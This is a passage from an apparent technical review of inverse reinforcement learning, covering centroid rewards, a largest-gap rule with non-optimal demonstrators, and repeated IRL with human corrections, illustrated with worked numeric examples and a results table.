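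A human auditor still has to choose the features, the prior and the model of how the expert's replies depend on the reward. She also decides how much uncertainty is too much and what to do about a flagged prompt. Most importantly, the final check compares training on the inferred reward with training on the true reward, and an auditor who already had the true reward would have little need for the audit. Without the true reward, she would have to read replies like "Edit. And" and recognise that something had gone wrong, which is the kind of inspection Abbeel and Ng ask for.

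### Best case, worst case and average case

Lazzati and Metelli divide the rules for using a feasible set in a new environment into three groups. A best-case rule uses any reward in the set for planning and does well if that reward is right. A worst-case rule selects the policy that minimises the largest regret over all rewards in the set. An average-case rule minimises average regret under some weighting of the rewards.

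The D and E example shows how these rules differ. Suppose the expert follows B and is optimal, and the true weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The first weight can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the new environment, where D is (1, 0.6) and E is (0, 0.7), D is better than E if the first weight is above about 0.09.

A best-case rule chooses E if it selects the weights (0, 1) and D if it selects (0.5, 0.5). Always playing D has a maximum regret of 0.1, and always playing E has a maximum regret of 0.45. The worst-case rule plays D on 82 per cent of runs and E on the rest, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.08. An average-case rule that treats every first weight from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely uses the mean, 0.25, and always plays D.

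Lazzati and Metelli consider best-case rules too optimistic and worst-case rules often too cautious. The worst-case rule is also hard to compute in general. It requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise every policy's largest regret is infinite. The choice of limit can change which policy the rule selects.

That leaves the average, which needs a prior. Ramachandran and Amir proposed one in which every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior is biased, because it can make some policies more likely than others to be the expert's before anyone has seen a demonstration.

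For example, an agent can either stop at once or go on and then choose left or right, after which the run ends. If the rewards for these four actions are drawn at random between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, going on is optimal about 62 per cent of the time, because the agent can then take the better of two further rewards. A seemingly neutral prior over rewards therefore favours experts who keep their options open.

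### The centroid rule

Their remedy uses the recipe for feasible rewards from the first section, which builds a reward from arbitrary state values V and penalties A for the actions the expert rejects. They limit V and A, rather than the rewards themselves, so that every policy gets an equal share of the prior. They then take the centroid, the mean of all the rewards in the limited set that fit the expert.

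The values V can be positive or negative and average to zero, and the penalties average to the same number for every rejected action. So after rescaling, the centroid gives 1 for taking the expert's action in a state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. In a state missing from the data, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. For an optimal, deterministic expert, one recorded visit to each state on the expert's path is enough to compute the centroid exactly. For a maximum causal entropy expert, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

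Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the training environment produces a policy that is optimal for the true reward if the model of the expert is right. In a new environment, planning with the centroid mostly makes the agent repeat the expert's actions.

In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, an expert moved around a 10-by-10 grid, and the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. They resembled a policy designed to take each action in each state about as often as the expert had. The main difference was that the centroid treats all visited cells equally, whereas the other policy gives more weight to cells where the expert spent more time. The simulations are illustrations, and Lazzati and Metelli did not compare their method with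 others because they thought the comparison would be unfair to the other methods.

The cart from the first section shows when replaying actions is a mistake. The expert takes the first road to the depot and stays there. Suppose someone then swaps the two roads' destinations, so that the first road leads to the yard. The centroid still gives a reward of 1 for taking the first road and 1 for every step at the depot. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the second road to the depot has a value of 9, and the best plan that uses the first road has a value of 7.6, so the cart ends up at the depot. With a discount factor of 0.7, these values are 2.3 and 2.6, so the cart shuttles between the junction and the yard, which is the wrong behavior if the expert wanted to be at the depot.

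The centroid rule replaces the designer's judgment with the assumption that no policy should be favored in advance. Lazzati and Metelli do not claim that real experts' rewards follow their prior, and they show that a prior that is neutral in the training environment may not be neutral in the new one. The rule also deliberately leaves out knowledge that designers often have, for example that people want to reach places and seldom care which button takes them there.

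### The largest gap over a known bad policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) reintroduces some prior knowledge. It uses several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. Someone states a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, and a reward is feasible if it satisfies all the limits. The rule chooses the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average value and the value of a baseline policy known to be much worse. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. If nothing better is available, it can be a policy that acts at random.

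This resembles the first iteration of Abbeel and Ng's loop, but no later iterations correct for a badly chosen baseline. In the A, B and C example, if the demonstrator is at (0.5, 0.5) and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, a limit of 0.1 leaves first weights from 0.4 to 0.6. If the baseline is C, all of these give the same gap, so the choice is arbitrary. If the baseline is A, the rule chooses (0.4, 0.6), and if the baseline is B, it chooses (0.6, 0.4).

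The main experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each added demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one shortcut, a different one each time. The table shows the regret of the truly best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, where zero is ideal:

| Demonstrators | Rule | With 1 | With 20 |
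|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Largest gap | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Largest gap | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy learns almost nothing from the specialists because it treats common behavior as good, and 19 out of 20 specialists ignore any given shortcut. The new rule treats each specialist as a separate constraint, so the majority can't override the one who knows the shortcut.

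A second test trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools, and each demonstrator was competent with only one. The learned score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent expected by chance.

These results depend on the stated limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, in which case the recovery guarantees no longer hold. If the limit is too loose, many rewards remain and the choice among them depends more on the baseline. When nobody knows the limits, the paper recommends starting with mild ones and tightening them while watching validation performance. That requires someone who can measure performance by a standard other than the reward the method is trying to learn.

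### Watching the same person across many tasks

The rules above choose a reward or policy without reducing the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it by observing the same person in many tasks. They split what the person wants into a fixed part, such as courtesy on the road, and a known reward for the current task, such as parking. An agent that considers only the parking reward might block a neighbouring car.

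If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the fixed part by binary search. It sets up a world in which the person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. Suppose a step in the yard is worth 0.3 to the person. With no penalty, the person stays, so the yard is worth at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 the person leaves, and with a penalty of 0.25 the person stays, so the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven demonstrations determine a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration covers all the states at once.

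When the tasks come from elsewhere, as they usually do, the agent proposes a policy for each new task. If the policy's regret is above a tolerance ε, the person objects and demonstrates the best policy. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. After an objection, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, keeps the half where the person's policy has the larger advantage over the agent's, and encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid.

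Amin and colleagues prove that the number of objections is at most 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance. With 15 features and a tolerance of 0.1, on a scale where the fixed part of a policy's value runs from −1 to 1, the limit is about 2,400. This limit assumes the worst case, where tasks are chosen to be as difficult as possible. Still, they show that for any algorithm, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d.

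An agent can draw few objections without having found the true reward. If the same task repeats forever, the agent copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more. If every available policy collects the same amount of some feature, no demonstration can reveal what that feature is worth. In either case, the agent may make mistakes when a different task arrives.

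This method removes the designer's choice among candidates but still needs a person to supervise the agent. The person must notice whether each proposal's regret exceeds the tolerance, and must give optimal corrections. A correction worse than the agent's own proposal can rule out the true weights. The version for single runs is more practical. The person checks each action and takes over at the state where a bad one occurs, because a new run from the beginning might never reach that state.

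Amin and colleagues write that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That is reasonable when the goal is to satisfy that person, but risky when the fault lies outside what the person sees. A supervisor who watches only an unrepresentative situation, as some of Solomon's participants did, would raise few objections, and the agent would keep its wrong weights.
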